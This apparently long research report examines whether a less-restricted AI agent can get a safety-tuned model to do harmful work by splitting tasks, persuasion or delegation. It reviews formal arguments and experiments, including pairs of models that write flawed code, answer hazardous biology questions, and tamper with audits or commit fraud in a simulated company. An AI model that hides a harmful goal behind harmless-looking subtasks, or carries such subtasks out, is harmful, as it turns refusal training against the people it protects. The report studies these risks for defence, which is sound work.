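# Can a less-restricted AI agent direct a safety-tuned language model into harmful work?

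## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text, code or commands in reply to instructions. Companies that build the most capable models usually train them to decline requests the company judges harmful, such as writing working malware. Other models rarely or never decline such requests. Most of these are less capable, but anyone can download them and run them in private.

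Someone who wants harmful work done must therefore choose between a less-restricted model that will take the job but do the hard parts badly and a more capable model that will refuse. The question is whether the less-restricted model can get the hard parts done by directing the more capable one. It would hold the harmful goal, plan the work, give the other model pieces of a task it would refuse as a whole, and combine the results. If that works, training a model to refuse gives its developer less protection than it seems to, because the protection depends partly on what other developers' models can do.

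In this report, a model is *safety-tuned* if its developer has trained it to decline harmful requests, and *less-restricted* if it rarely refuses them, either because it had little safety training or because somebody removed that training.

### What stands between a request and an answer

A language model learns to refuse after it has learned to predict text, when its developer trains it further with examples and rewards, including rewards for declining certain requests. The trained model may not refuse consistently, so researchers measure its *refusal rate*, the share of requests it declines. They measure attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test tasks that the attacker completes. Each study has its own rule for what counts as complete, so a 40% success rate may mean quite different things in two studies.

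OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the older form of this training, which taught a model to read the prompt and then either comply in full or refuse. This can work well for plainly harmful prompts, but it struggles with *dual-use* ones, such as a question about fireworks that could come from somebody planning a holiday display or building a bomb. With GPT-5, the company moved to judging the answer instead. Training now penalises answers that break OpenAI's policies, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards the rest for being helpful. OpenAI reports that the remaining unsafe answers are less severe. The change matters for someone who asks a suspicious question, but probably less for someone who asks an innocent-looking one, since an answer that is harmless by itself passes under either scheme.

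A model can assess a request only from the information it receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, tells the model to obey users and developers unless a request falls into a category that calls for refusal or a partial answer. OpenAI also acknowledges in the document that a model called directly by outside software cannot determine how its messages relate to what an end user does or sees.

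Developers use other safeguards besides refusal. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can add *classifiers*, programs that check incoming requests and outgoing answers and block the ones that look dangerous. The developer can also review accounts and suspend a customer whose use looks like preparation for an attack. A simple classifier, like the model itself, assesses only the current exchange. *Stateful monitoring* assesses a user's requests together over time. This matters here because a project that an agent has divided into separate requests may look suspicious only as a whole.

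### How a model comes to be less restricted

None of this machinery comes with an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anybody can download, run privately and alter. Some makers of such models do little safety training. Even when they do more, further training can undo it, and recent methods do this while preserving the model's capability, according to the literature review in *Bait* (2026). Altered versions have circulated openly for years. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) counted 771 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with names indicating that refusals had been removed.

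People continue to make less-restricted versions of newly released models. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) compares official versions of Google's Gemma 4 with less-restricted derivatives, using the same tools and budgets. Its working hypothesis is that the derivatives may do better on security tasks that require building or validating something, because those steps resemble what refusal training discourages. If so, removing refusals would increase what a model accomplishes as well as what it agrees to attempt.

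### Agents, orchestrators and subordinates

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop instead of stopping after each answer, as a chatbot does. It plans, uses tools such as a web browser, reads the results and acts on them. When several models work together, the *orchestrator* is the agent that holds the overall goal and instructs the others. A *subordinate* receives those instructions and may have no other information about the task.

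Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an ordinary office task, finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched one step at a time and failed. The multi-agent system found the correct answers by dividing the job among subagents, each with its own *context window* (the text that a model can read at one time). A subagent looking up the directors of one chip maker doesn't need to know who wants the list, and the request would read the same whether the list was for a pension fund's annual report or a campaign of fraudulent emails.

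In that system the stronger model, Claude Opus 4, led, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did the searching. The worry here concerns the reverse arrangement, in which a weaker model calls a stronger one. This is also an ordinary commercial product, which customers use to save money. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, a smaller model carries a task from start to finish and consults the larger Opus when it meets a decision that it cannot reasonably solve. Anthropic's documentation now lists Claude Fable 5.1 as a possible advisor too. An important difference from the harmful case is that the advisor reads the shared context, so it sees what the job is. An orchestrator with a harmful goal would have good reason to hide the job from the model it calls.

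### Persuasion, decomposition and delegation

There are three ways in which a less-restricted orchestrator might get work out of a safety-tuned model, and they call for different defences.

*Persuasion* means asking the model for something it refuses to do and pressing it until it complies. When this succeeds, refusal training has failed, because the model has produced what its developer trained it to refuse. People in the field call this a jailbreak. A developer can at least try to prevent it with better training.

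*Decomposition* means dividing a harmful task into parts and asking the safety-tuned model, in separate requests, only for the parts it accepts. The refusal training may work exactly as its developer intended, and the harm still happens. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) concludes from queries like these, which can serve harmless or harmful ends, that robustness against adversarial prompts cannot be enough for safety.

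*Delegation* means giving instructions as the model's superior in an agent system without stating their purpose. When it works, it works because developers want their models to be good subordinates. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has Claude treat an *operator* (a business that builds on the model) like a relatively trusted manager, whose reasonable instructions an employee follows without being given reasons. An orchestrator counts as an operator or a user for its subagents. That passage describes Claude directing other copies of Claude, but Anthropic also writes that a party's standing depends on its role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is. Claude should still give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows, refuse some instructions whatever the stated reason, and keep the same values with an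 AI superior as with a human one. The deference is deliberate and seems hard to do without, because a subagent that demanded a justification for every search would be useless.

Delegation and decomposition can both leave the overall purpose out of the request, but they differ in why the model complies. A model given a decomposed subtask would do it for any stranger who asked, while a model given a delegated one might otherwise have hesitated but goes ahead because of who appears to be asking and how little it has been told about the rest of the work.

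*SEAM* (2026) gives some idea of how much a missing purpose can matter. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the user does not mention the harm and the agent has to piece it together from successive screens. The open-weight and flagship models in the main comparison carried out the harm in 71–92% of tasks without extended reasoning, and in 18–52% with it. When the user's instruction included a single sentence describing the hazard, the figure fell to 1–22%, with the screens unchanged. Proprietary models did the harm far less often, but they also did less of the work, with Claude Opus 5 stopping on roughly a quarter to a third of the harmless tasks. These agents took their instructions from a user and not from another model, so the result applies to delegation only by analogy. The analogy seems close, though, because a subordinate that receives one piece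 of a job also has to infer what the job is.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, goes further, arguing that safety for agents cannot be trained into a model at all and must be enforced where actions can be checked against a known authority. Refusal training was developed for chatbots, where the harm lies in the text the model produces. For an agent, whether deleting an account is harmful depends on who authorised the deletion, and the model's input does not contain that fact. The paper's claim seems somewhat too strong for harms that a model can work out from its surroundings, at least, since extended reasoning considerably reduced harmful actions in *SEAM*. The argument is much stronger where the orchestrator has removed the clues that would reveal the harm.

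### Where the question comes from

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives the clearest early statement of the threat from pairing models in this way. It starts from the premise that the strongest released models refuse harmful requests and the ones that refuse less are too weak for complex harmful work, so each looks safe when a developer tests it alone. In its formal model, an adversary can use all of the models.

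The adversary has a set of models *M*, a transcript *τ* of everything it has asked and received so far, and a test *r*, where *r(o)* = 1 if an output *o* is the malicious thing that it wants. At turn *n* it picks a model and a prompt:

*a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)*

The adversary receives the output *oₙ = mₙ(xₙ)*, wins if *r(oₙ)* = 1, and otherwise tries again until it runs out of rounds. The most important part is the function *a*, the adversary's strategy. In the experiments, *a* was simple. A person set the steps in advance, the strong model solved harmless tasks, and the weak model used the results for the harmful task. Even so, the pairs mostly did better than either model alone.

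Jones and colleagues called these results a lower bound and named stronger strategies that they had not tried, among them "using the weak model as a general agent that repeatedly calls the strong model". In the formal terms, the weak model would then take over much of *a*. It would read each reply, identify what was still missing and decide what to ask next. They thought this would probably enable further misuse, but they did not test it. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 keeps the sentence about the general agent. It also adds a definition under which a model is safe with respect to a malicious task when it fails to accomplish that task itself. Two models can therefore both meet this definition even if they can accomplish the task together.

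### What would have to be true

For the agent version of the attack to matter, three things have to hold.

**The orchestrator has to plan well enough.** It must identify the parts of the work it can't do, describe them so that another model can do them, judge the answers and combine them. This is hard even for strong models working on harmless tasks. Anthropic found in 2025 that subagents need an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, and that short, vague instructions led them to misread the task or repeat one another's searches. Early versions of the lead agent created 50 subagents for simple queries. Models have improved since then, but an orchestrator with a harmful purpose faces an added difficulty, because the details that help the subordinate do better work also help it infer what the work is for. A weak planner may be unable to write a description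 that is detailed enough to be useful without giving the subordinate reason to refuse.

**A less-restricted agent can succeed only if the safety-tuned model does the work it is given.** The model's refusal rate in ordinary chat is a poor guide to whether it will. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside a *harness*, the software that turns a model into an agent. With one model, a harness called DrugAgent raised compliance with openly harmful requests by 70 percentage points, to 72%. Other harnesses barely changed compliance or reduced it. An automated persuasion attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 2% of requests when the model ran on its own and on 38–60% when it ran inside a harness. The effect of a harness can therefore be very large, and its direction depends on the model and harness, so a developer has to measure it in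 each case.

**The pair has to beat what the attacker could do without the safety-tuned model.** The name for this difference is *uplift*:

*uplift = success with the pair − success with the best alternative that leaves out the safety-tuned model*

Measuring uplift requires comparing the pair's attack success rate with the rate the less-restricted model achieves alone. If the pair completes 40% of a set of harmful tasks, the safety-tuned model has contributed a great deal if the less-restricted model completes 5% by itself, but almost nothing if it completes 38%. The less-restricted model's solo rate also rises whenever somebody releases a better open-weight model, so uplift measured in one year may not hold in the next.

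Jones and colleagues tested each model on the whole task, and also on the divided task with no partner, to separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of a second model. They also point out that the adversary must be limited in some way, because one that could already produce the malicious output could "misuse" a model just by having it copy that output, which is no cause for concern. A limit arises naturally when the misuse has to run automatically, or when the models can do things that no human attacker can. They acknowledge that they did not try exhaustively to jailbreak the strong models, so direct persuasion might have done better than the pairing on some tasks. In those cases, the strong model would still provide uplift, but the weak partner would be unnecessary.

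All of this has to hold on the same task. A model that can plan office research may still be bad at planning an intrusion, and a subordinate model that accepts a coding request may refuse the one request the plan depends on.

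## Theoretical arguments about refusing one request at a time

In the formal setup of Jones and colleagues, only one output has to pass the adversary's test *r*. A strong model could therefore refuse every harmful request and still appear many times in the transcript of a successful attack. If the set *M* contains only one model, or copies of one, the setup reduces to ordinary misuse of that model. The adversary gains from a larger set when the models have different strengths.

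The adversary in this model has to be limited in some way. When a less-restricted agent runs the attack and the person behind it supplies only the goal, the limit is the agent's ability, because the strategy *a* can be no better than the agent's planning.

This describes the contest but doesn't show that the adversary can win it. Showing that it can would require some reason to think harmful tasks can be divided into parts that a safety-tuned model will do.

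### Combining permitted answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, offered such a reason. They treat a developer's policy as a set *P* of permitted strings of text. A safeguard is then a function that lets through any string in *P* and replaces every other string with something that is in *P*, such as a refusal. A forbidden string *w* consists of parts *e₁* to *eₙ*, arranged by a structure *S*:

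*w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)*

If every part belongs to *P*, a user who knows *S* can ask for each part in a separate conversation and assemble *w* afterwards. The safeguard makes no mistake, since every string it lets through is permitted, but it has no access to the other parts or to *S*. Forbidding the parts as well doesn't help much, because the user can divide any text further, down to single letters, and a model that isn't allowed to produce letters is useless.

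Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea. His fiction describes a loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots each do something that looks innocent to them but together poison a human.

The example of single letters also shows a limit of the argument. Somebody who asks for a text letter by letter must already know the text, so the model has contributed nothing. The 2023 paper concedes that the user has to know *S* and which permitted requests will produce the parts, and that the practical risk needs judging case by case. The argument shows that a forbidden text can always be divided into permitted parts, but not that the parts can be large enough to help the attacker while still looking harmless. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot between tasks.

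Jones and colleagues relax one of the requirements. In the 2023 argument, a single restricted model supplies all the parts, so all of them must be permitted. An attacker who also has a weak, less-restricted model can include a forbidden part in the plan if that part is easy. The attack still requires *S*, which the less-restricted model must supply in the agent version.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to three capabilities. One agent has *u₁*, another has *u₂*, and a rule makes a forbidden capability *f* available when both are present, so the agents can reach *f* together but not alone. Here, *u₁* would be the willingness to do the forbidden part and *u₂* the skill to do the hard part. Spera works at a company and has a provisional patent on the associated checking method. He acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new, since security researchers have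 spent decades studying attackers who combine separate privileges. He also examined 900 records of software agents using several tools and found that 42.6% of them included steps that needed more than one capability at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common in agent work generally, though it isn't evidence about harmful tasks. The scheme also treats a capability as either present or absent, so it can't represent a model that refuses some of the time or a partner that plans badly.

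Both arguments work against a safeguard that judges each request separately, which *TwinGate* (2026) calls *stateless*. Such a safeguard allows a whole task if it allows each part on its own. Stateful monitoring, which considers requests together, can catch the combination, but only if the provider can connect the requests. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a revised version of the 2023 argument, that an attacker may spread the parts over several accounts or several companies' models.

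### Limits on any filter

A second group of results concerns whether a filter could recognise harmful content even when all of it is in one place. The 2023 paper relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that tried to block code according to what the code does would therefore misjudge some programs or fail to reach an answer.

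Franco and Gershenson (2026) extend this to agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They describe an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous requires predicting whether the first program will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program and input. They also conclude that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group.

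The 2023 paper acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Franco and Gershenson find that the question has a computable answer when context, values and running time are limited. It is still PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in the worst case.

Another result in the 2023 paper does cover outputs of limited length. If a model can apply any reversible transformation the user requests to its answer, such as encryption, then any harmless-looking output could encode a forbidden one. A filter without access to the transformation must therefore permit every output or none. The result assumes that the model carries out arbitrary transformations correctly and is willing to produce the forbidden content. It therefore applies mainly to filters placed around a compliant model, and less to a model that declines the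 harmful request and does only the harmless parts.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) finds that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are large computational barriers to filtering prompts or outputs from outside the model. It concludes that judgment has to be part of the intelligent system itself. Even if that is right, building judgment into the model doesn't help much against decomposition, because a model with excellent judgment still receives the same isolated fragment as a filter would.

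These are all worst-case results. The 2024 paper acknowledges that attackers may not be able to reliably find or exploit the undecidable cases, and that the field may end up relying on empirical demonstrations of safety instead of guarantees. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit but is still useful. The undecidability results therefore add fairly little to the case against per-request refusal. The combination argument is more troubling because it would apply even to a filter that never made an error.

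### Measuring what the attacker learns

The combination argument treats every string as either permitted or forbidden, so it doesn't measure how much a permitted answer helps an adversary. In their later *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues replace this division with a measure of how much an answer helps. They distinguish a *security adversary*, who wants the model to produce a forbidden output, from an *inferential adversary*, who wants to learn something and doesn't care whether any single answer breaks a rule.

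Suppose a harmful question has one correct answer. Let *p₀* be the probability that the attacker gives that answer before consulting the safety-tuned model and *p₁* the probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is:

*leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)*

The logarithm measures how far the attacker's belief has moved. By itself, it would give the same score to an attacker who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009, since both have become nine times as confident. The second attacker is still almost certain to be wrong, so the definition multiplies the logarithm by the final belief. With natural logarithms, the scores are then about 1.98 and 0.02. If a harmful question has several harmful answers, the definition adds up their scores and excludes any confidence the attacker gains in harmless answers.

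A defence in this framework has to keep the expected leakage below some limit *ε*, whatever the attacker asks or believed beforehand. But small leaks can add up. If a mechanism leaks at most *ε* per request and judges each request separately, the bound for *k* requests is *kε* plus a term for dependence between the answers, and this term disappears under certain independence conditions. With *ε* = 0.02, a hundred requests could in principle leak 2, about the same as the jump from 0.1 to 0.9. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) describes a similar relation for attacks in general, in which an attacker needs fewer queries when each answer reveals more.

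The trade-off with usefulness follows from applying the same measure to honest users. The paper defines a user's benefit as the information gained about an honest question, and derives an upper bound that in words comes to:

*usefulness ≤ ε + what the harmful answer leaves open about the honest question + information that moves the attacker towards harmless answers*

The bound uses the harmful question and attacker that make the last two terms smallest. A poisoner and a doctor treating a poisoning may want nearly the same facts. The answer to the poisoner's question would then also answer most of the doctor's, so a mechanism that reveals almost nothing to the poisoner may have to reveal almost nothing to the doctor too. Someone asking about pastry would lose much less, because the answer to the poisoner's question answers hardly any of theirs.

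To use this bound, a developer would have to specify in advance the harmful questions and the range of beliefs that attackers might start with. The bound is also only a ceiling on usefulness, so it doesn't estimate how much usefulness a real model would lose under a particular defence. The paper's measurements use multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because the attacking model's probability for each option can be read directly. For a task like writing malware, the set of harmful answers is every program that works, and it is hard to see how anyone would compute the sum. The measure also seems to fit knowledge better than labour. An attacker who gets code in a minute that they could have written themselves in a month has saved a lot of time, but perhaps not gained much information.

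### A worked example with invented numbers

The theory leaves out how often each step succeeds, which in practice may matter more than whether an attack is possible. Suppose a harmful task has a hard part that is permitted and an easy part that is forbidden. A weak, less-restricted model succeeds on the hard part with probability 0.10 and on the easy part with probability 0.95. A strong, safety-tuned model succeeds on the hard part with probability 0.90 and always refuses the easy part. The numbers are invented, and the outcome of each step is independent of the others.

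| Arrangement | Calculation | Success | Uplift over weak model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 0.10 × 0.95 | 0.095 | – |
| Strong model alone | refuses the forbidden part | 0 | – |
| Pair, hard part in one request | 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.76 |
| Pair, hard part in four requests, each answered with probability 0.8 | 0.8⁴ × 0.855 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a correct plan half the time | 0.5 × 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

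The weak and strong models together do nine times as well as the weak model alone when the task divides cleanly and every request gets an answer. Most of that advantage disappears when the hard part takes four requests and the orchestrator plans unreliably. If the orchestrator planned correctly less than about 27% of the time, the attacker would do better using the weak model alone.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If the orchestrator could ask each question twice, with an independent chance of an answer each time, the last figure would rise from 0.18 to 0.36. Independence is doubtful, since a model that has declined a request once is probably more likely than average to decline it again. Improving the weak model has two opposing effects. Doubling its success on the hard part to 0.20 would raise its solo rate to 0.19, enough to eliminate the uplift in the last row, but a model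 that improved this much would probably plan better too.

The developer could also make the strong model more cautious. If it answered only half of the permitted requests, the four-request attack would succeed about 5% of the time even with perfect planning, which is less often than the weak model succeeds alone. But an honest user with a four-part job of the same kind would get all four answers only about 6% of the time.

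### The search-engine objection

One might object that if a safety-tuned model is unsafe because someone could combine its permitted answers into something harmful, then so is nearly every useful source of information. People can also get answers to harmless questions one at a time from search engines, textbooks and librarians without saying what the answers are for. Jones and colleagues come close to making this objection. They note that a model that could only explain information well, for instance by summarising server logs, could still enable misuse by preparing complicated material for a weaker model. They add that good explanations also help people fix bugs and notice attacks, and that the benefits of some capabilities may outweigh the harms.

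The objection works against any view that a model is unsafe merely because it can contribute to harm, but it works less well against a claim about uplift.

An attacker already has search engines, so a fair comparison should give the weak model access to one and count only what the strong model adds. This added help, called uplift, can be small. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that internet searches and open-weight models without safety training were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. They argue that uplift shows up only on tasks that meet three conditions: the weak model cannot do them, the strong model refuses them when asked directly, and an equally strong model without refusals could do them.

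This answers the objection but somewhat weakens the original argument. No useful tool can be guaranteed safe by refusing one request at a time, and this gives a developer little reason to change anything. A developer would have a reason if a particular model added a great deal to what attackers can already do, but only measurement can establish that.

When several companies release similar models, an uplift baseline that leaves out only one developer's model can also miss what safety-tuned models contribute as a group. If two safety-tuned models are equally helpful to an attacker, each adds nothing once the other is available. Each developer could then truthfully report an uplift of zero, even though the attacker would lose a lot if both models were withdrawn.

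## Experiments that split a harmful task between two models

The worked example above assumed that a weak model succeeds at the hard part of a task one time in ten and a strong one nine times in ten. Jones and colleagues measured some of the first such rates for real pairs of models. They used models released in 2023 and early 2024, which are now several generations old, so the success rates are a poor guide to present risk. The study's design matters more, because later studies built on it and tried to fix its weaknesses.

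### Pairs of models from 2023 and 2024

The largest experiment used pairs of models to write programs with a deliberate security flaw, the kind somebody might slip into shared software and exploit later. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, wrote 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class and three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 tasks. A person decided in advance how to divide all of them between a strong model and a weak one. The strong model wrote ordinary code from a request that didn't mention the flaw, and the weak model then added the flaw. The strong models were three sizes of Claude 3, and the weak ones were five open-weight chat models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

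Each model also attempted the tasks alone, once in a single request and once in the same two steps. Splitting the work mostly didn't help a model working alone, and both Mistral models did worse with two steps than with a single request.

| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
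| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% alone in both arrangements because it refused nearly everything. Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest chat model of that generation, rarely produced code that both worked and contained the flaw. Together they reached 43%, the paper's clearest example of an unsafe combination of models that each look safe when tested alone.

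Mixtral gained much less, from 25% to 31%. Each figure has a published standard error of about 2.6 points. If the two runs were independent, the gap would be about 1.6 times its own standard error, so it could well be due to chance. With Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three strong models, Mixtral did very slightly worse than it did alone.

The 40-point jump for Llama is also larger than the uplift, because Llama alone wasn't the attacker's best alternative. Anyone who could download Llama could also download Mixtral, which succeeded on 25% of the tasks alone. The best pair, Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 50%, so adding Claude raised the attacker's success rate on these tasks by about 24 points, doubling it.

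Jones and colleagues conclude that this kind of misuse will get worse as both weak and strong models improve. The evidence about the strong models is fairly consistent, since Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models. Results for the weak models are less consistent. Llama 2 70B did far better with a partner than the smaller Llamas, but the 7B version beat the 13B one, and Mistral 7B beat the larger Mixtral by 18 points. The smaller models may have done better in these cases because altering someone else's code without breaking it is a somewhat different skill from writing it.

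For some harmful tasks, people can't easily specify a way to divide the work that succeeds every time. Jones and colleagues therefore had the weak model divide it. The weak model proposed harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used those solutions as examples when attempting the harmful task. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral paired with Claude 3 Opus did best, succeeding on 22%. Mixtral succeeded on 11% alone and on 8.5% when it used its own solutions as examples. Pairing raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 2% to 5%.

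The researchers used the same method to write tweets meant to lower a user's opinion of a politician. Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus together did 5 points better than either model alone when the tweets had to work on one user, and 33 points better when they had to work on two at once. This fits the idea that a strong partner helps more on harder tasks. It is weak evidence of how the tweets would affect real people, because GPT-4 simulated the users and their tweet histories came from fake accounts in a Russian disinformation operation.

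GPT-4 also judged whether each program worked in both coding experiments and, in the one on security flaws, whether the flaw was there. Jones and colleagues say that having experts label all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and that even some of the authors struggled to assess the code unaided. They argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain. That seems right, because the errors would have to favour the pairs very heavily, though some bias is possible if code that starts from Claude's work looks more convincing. A difference as small as Mixtral's six points could still come from grading errors. In a further experiment, on explicit images, the authors graded the shuffled pictures themselves without knowing which system had made each one. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and an older open image model together reached 30% on unusual scenes, against at most 2% for either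 alone, so the advantage of pairing doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement.

Among the strong models, Claude 3 Opus refused the example tasks in the paper, but Brown and colleagues report that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't. An attacker with access to those models could have asked for the whole task. Brown and colleagues also object that Jones and colleagues never compared splitting with established ways of persuading a model to comply.

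The steps were fixed in advance, so the weak model never asked a follow-up question to fill a gap in an answer. This was true even in the hacking experiment, where the weak model chose the harmless tasks itself.

### Questions that the weak model gets wrong

Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), a test that meets their conditions for measuring uplift, by generating thousands of questions and discarding nearly all of them.

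GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from a public test of hazardous biological knowledge to make them more harmful. Brown and colleagues kept the 4,042 of 4,800 candidates on which three strong, compliant models gave the same answer. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused 1,227 of these. Two weaker open-weight models then tried the refused questions, and the final set consists of 50 that they got wrong in at least four out of five runs. That is about 1% of the 4,800 candidates, though an appendix describes three rounds of generation totaling 7,500, which would make it about 0.7%.

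The last filter removed 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. Somebody guessing blindly among four options would get at least four out of five wrong about 63% of the time, so luck can't account for that many correct answers. An attacker could therefore already use an open-weight model to answer most of the questions Claude refused, at least some of the time.

The less-restricted helper in the attack was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. It divided each question into parts, passed them to the strong model and chose an answer from the replies. Brown and colleagues allowed at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. They applied the same limit to four persuasion methods, and also tried a version of the helper they had trained to divide questions better.

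| Strong model | Asked directly | Best persuasion method | Splitting | Splitting, trained helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 45% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 42% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 53% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 79% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 82% | 81% |

Splitting the task worked much better than persuasion with GPT-5, but with most of the other models, persuasion did about as well as splitting or better. When asked directly, GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right because it refused almost all of them. One persuasion method did no better, the other three reached 13–19%, and splitting reached 45–51%.

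Brown and colleagues say that splitting affects the safest models most. The GPT-5 results strongly support this, but the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results don't. Although Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused nearly everything, the best persuasion method worked on it as well as splitting did. Plausibly, developers had made models much better at resisting persuasion by the time of GPT-5 and had made less progress against splitting, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one model.

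In the split version, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts, so its refusal training still stopped more than half of the requests. At that rate, the task with four required parts in the previous section's worked example would almost always fail. Refusals matter less on a multiple-choice question, because a partial answer may be enough to rule out some of the options. Listing the options also removes part of the planning, since an attacker with an open-ended goal would have to come up with the possibilities first.

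### The right baseline for the gain

The fifty-point gain in the GPT-5 row overstates how much GPT-5 helps the attacker. The gain is measured from 1.3%, which reflects how rarely GPT-5 answers when asked directly. An attacker who got nothing from GPT-5 would use the weak model's answer or guess. The published examples have four options, so guessing gets about 25%.

Brown and colleagues therefore subtract the weak model's own score on the same questions, and describe Qwen's performance as near random guessing. If that means about 25%, GPT-5 contributed roughly 20 points with the ordinary helper and 26 with the trained one. Someone who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same as the better attack. This gain is substantial, but only about half as large as it appears when the attack is compared with direct requests.

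The filtering kept questions partly because the weak models did badly on them, and some of those failures will have been bad luck. The same models would probably do a little better on a second try, so a fair baseline needs new runs on the finished set.

The filter makes uplift easier to detect, but it also makes the set a poor basis for estimating how common uplift is. The 51% applies to questions chosen because the attacker needed help with them, a small fraction of those Claude refused. The average gain from a strong partner across all 1,227 refused questions would probably be much smaller.

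The set is also small, with 50 questions worth two points each. If we treat them as a sample from a larger pool, the uncertainty on a score near 50% is about 7 points either way. The 32-point gap between splitting and the best persuasion method on GPT-5 is well outside that range, but the difference between 45% and 51% could be chance unless a question-by-question comparison shows otherwise. The answer key also warrants some caution, because Brown and colleagues used agreement among three strong models as a stand-in for correctness, and one of those models, GPT-4.1, had written the questions.

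Two checks make the results more believable. First, across ten models that rarely refuse, BSD scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for the original public questions, so the BSD questions do seem to require knowledge of biology. Second, splitting lowered accuracy on harmless questions, which the strong model will answer whole. Jones and colleagues found the same when a single model did both steps. Splitting therefore seems to help only when the strong model would otherwise refuse.

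Splitting gave less uplift on a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the strong models refusing fewer of those questions when asked directly, which left less lost performance for splitting to recover. They also found that the divided requests were harder for a filter to detect than persuasion attempts.

BSD can't measure whether anyone could use the answers, because its questions only require choosing the right option out of four. The next set of experiments is closer to carrying out a project.

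### Agents inside a simulated company

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested agents that act on computer systems instead of answering questions. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, file storage, code repositories and a chat system. The tasks include falsifying audit records, stealing data and committing financial fraud, and nearly half involve audit tampering or financial crime. They come from 101 hand-written templates and use an average of 2.6 of the company's services. The attacker already has an agent with working access to the company's systems, and so resembles a dishonest employee more than an outside hacker.

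Each of seven agents received every task in two forms, as a single harmful instruction and as a series of smaller instructions, six on average, with the agent's conversation history cleared after each. Only the state of the company's systems carried over between steps, such as a file left by an earlier step. A task counted as complete only if it passed all of its checks. About three quarters of the checks were fixed rules that inspected what had happened in the systems, which is stronger evidence than a model's opinion of some code. GPT-4o judged the rest and agreed with one of the authors on 91% of a sample.

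| | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, six agents | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Completions, six agents | at most 3% | 43–68% |
| Refusals, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Completions, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

The six agents in the upper rows ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. They refused around nine in ten tasks when given them whole but completed about half or more when the tasks were divided, even though Kothamasu and colleagues counted a divided task as refused if the agent declined any part.

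Between 68% and 97% of the incomplete divided tasks failed for reasons unrelated to safety, because the agent made a mistake or couldn't operate some service. The newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. They ran the larger models only once each, so the exact ranking of the agents may not be reliable.

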